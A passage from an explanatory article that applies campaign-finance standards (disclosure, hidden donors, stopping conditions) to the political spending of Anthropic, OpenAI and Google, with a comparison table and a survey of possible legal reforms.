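**Hidden donors.** PSEG, a New Jersey energy company, has unusually strict rules for giving to 501(c)(4) groups, which the CPA reprints in its index. A group seeking money should explain what the gift is for, identify its decision-makers and promise to keep the money separate. Two senior executives must approve the gift, and if it exceeds $250,000, a board committee must hear of it within one business day. Each of Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action was 80 times that amount. But the rules don't require a group to name its other donors, so they would not have prevented the problem of hidden donors at Public First Action.

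Anonymity can protect people. In 1958 the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama force the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership list, because members faced violence and the loss of their jobs. An AI researcher who gives to a group that her employer dislikes faces a much smaller but real risk. The $10,000 threshold would shield most such donors, but not large donors, whose influence voters have most reason to know about.

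**Why lobbying isn't enough.** Self-defence is usually justified only when milder means won't work, and the same condition applies to election spending. Anthropic, for example, would need to explain why it could no longer rely on lobbying as it had with SB 53. Defenders of abstention will point out that this is the easiest standard to satisfy with empty words. But the explanation would let people later compare the lab's stated aim with what the money did. Defenders of spending will say that a lab can't try everything else before an election. A lab could address this by writing one explanation for a whole campaign instead of one for each donation.

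**Stopping.** Rivals who each wait for the other to stop can go on spending for years. A lab might promise to stop once a federal safety law passes, once it has given $50 million, or once a named opponent closes its super PAC. Supporters of spending raise the serious objection that an opponent who knows the limit can plan to outspend a total or wait for a date to pass. Conditions that depend on the opponent's conduct avoid this problem, because the opponent can trigger them only by stopping its own spending. Abstainers will doubt that a lab would keep its promise, and nothing in the standard would force it to.

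A lab could pass all seven tests and still give $40 million in a country where most people give nothing. The tests deal with secrecy, conflicts within the company and open-ended spending. Addressing the complaint that rich companies have more say than ordinary citizens would require a limit on how much they can spend.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compared

The table applies the standards to the two labs with safety missions and to Google, which does not have one. "Unknown" means no public evidence settles the matter.

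| Standard | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Partly met. It announced both gifts, but confirmed the first one's restriction only when Transformer asked | Partly met. California's regulator lists its $10 million ballot measure gift, which OpenAI left out of its June statement | Partly met. The Center for Political Accountability credits it with naming recipients and amounts, but twice a year |
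| One account | Not met. Anthropic's July announcement covers only the company's gifts, and Amodei's appear in federal filings | Not met. OpenAI treats its president's gifts as separate from the company | Unknown. The Center for Political Accountability does not grade executives' personal gifts |
| Matching positions | Partly met. Anthropic publishes detailed positions and, as Axios reported, left one trade group over a conflict. Whether it still pays TechNet is unknown | Unknown. The positions in OpenAI's June statement are too general to test | Partly met. The Center for Political Accountability found that it publishes the positions behind its spending. Whether recipients share them is unknown |
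| Board and staff | Unknown | Unknown. Transformer reported that staff confronted Lehane in May, but not whether they have a formal say | Board approval not met, according to the Center for Political Accountability, though a committee reviews the spending. Staff voice unknown |
| No hidden donors | Not met. Transformer found at least $5.5 million from Public First Action's unnamed donors in super PACs | Probably met. Lehane told Gold that it gives nothing to 501(c)(4) groups, though Nathan Leamer of Build American AI contradicted this | Unknown. The Center for Political Accountability found that it bars election use of its gifts, which doesn't show whether recipients name their donors |
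| Why not lobbying | Partly met. Anthropic wanted to "raise the salience" of AI policy, but did not explain why lobbying could not | Unknown for the ballot measure | Unknown |
| Stopping | Not met. Anthropic's July announcement gives no condition | Not met. OpenAI's June statement promises only to disclose a change of approach | Unknown |

Google has the best-documented record on disclosure, although it claims no safety mission. Shareholders have pressed listed companies for this kind of disclosure since 2004, but neither lab had public shareholders until Anthropic's shares began trading in November. Investors can now file disclosure proposals at Anthropic. The founders could outvote them, but they would have to reject the proposals publicly.

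Counting passes and failures would be misleading. OpenAI does well on the hidden donors standard mainly because the company has given little, while the $25 million that caused it the most trouble falls under the single account standard, which it fails. Anthropic could easily improve its record by publishing its gift agreement and making any third gift conditional on the group naming its large donors.

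### Laws that would do some of this work

The lab that most needs voluntary standards is the least likely to adopt them. Campaign Legal Center recommends legal reforms that would strengthen disclosure, better enforce the rule that outside groups must be independent of candidates, and end unlimited spending.

The best-known disclosure bill is the DISCLOSE Act, which would make groups that spend on elections name donors of $10,000 or more, even when the money has passed through another group. It would have applied to the $5.5 million from Public First Action. The House passed a version in 2010, but the bill has repeatedly failed in the Senate, including on a 49–49 vote in 2022. Regulators could have done some of this without a new law, but since 2015 Congress has used spending bills to stop the SEC from requiring companies to disclose their political spending and the tax authorities from writing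 a clearer rule on how much election work a 501(c)(4) group may do.

Congress could also extend the ban on political gifts by federal contractors to their parent and sister companies. That would stop gifts like one that Transformer reported, in which Perplexity, an AI search company and government contractor, gave $100,000 to Leading the Future through a technically separate entity called Perplex AI.

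Enforcing the rule that super PACs stay independent of campaigns would affect both sides of the AI fight. A watchdog told Transformer that Dream NYC, a super PAC supporting Bores, had close enough ties to his campaign to raise concerns about illegal coordination. But the rule needs a working FEC to enforce it, and since *NRSC v. FEC*, donors can get around it by giving through the parties.

Public funding makes candidates less dependent on large donors. New York City matches small donations from residents eight to one in races for city offices. Bores was running for Congress, and congressional races have no such program. Public funding programs also can't give candidates extra money when opponents or outside groups outspend them. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona law that did this.

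Caps on gifts to super PACs would have the most effect, since they would bind Brockman and Amodei as well as their companies. In 2024 about three-quarters of Maine's voters approved a $5,000 limit, but in July 2025 a federal judge blocked it as a violation of the First Amendment. To overcome such rulings, reformers would need new justices or a constitutional amendment, which takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. When the Senate last came close to voting on such an amendment, in 2014, the proposal had 54 supporters and needed 67.
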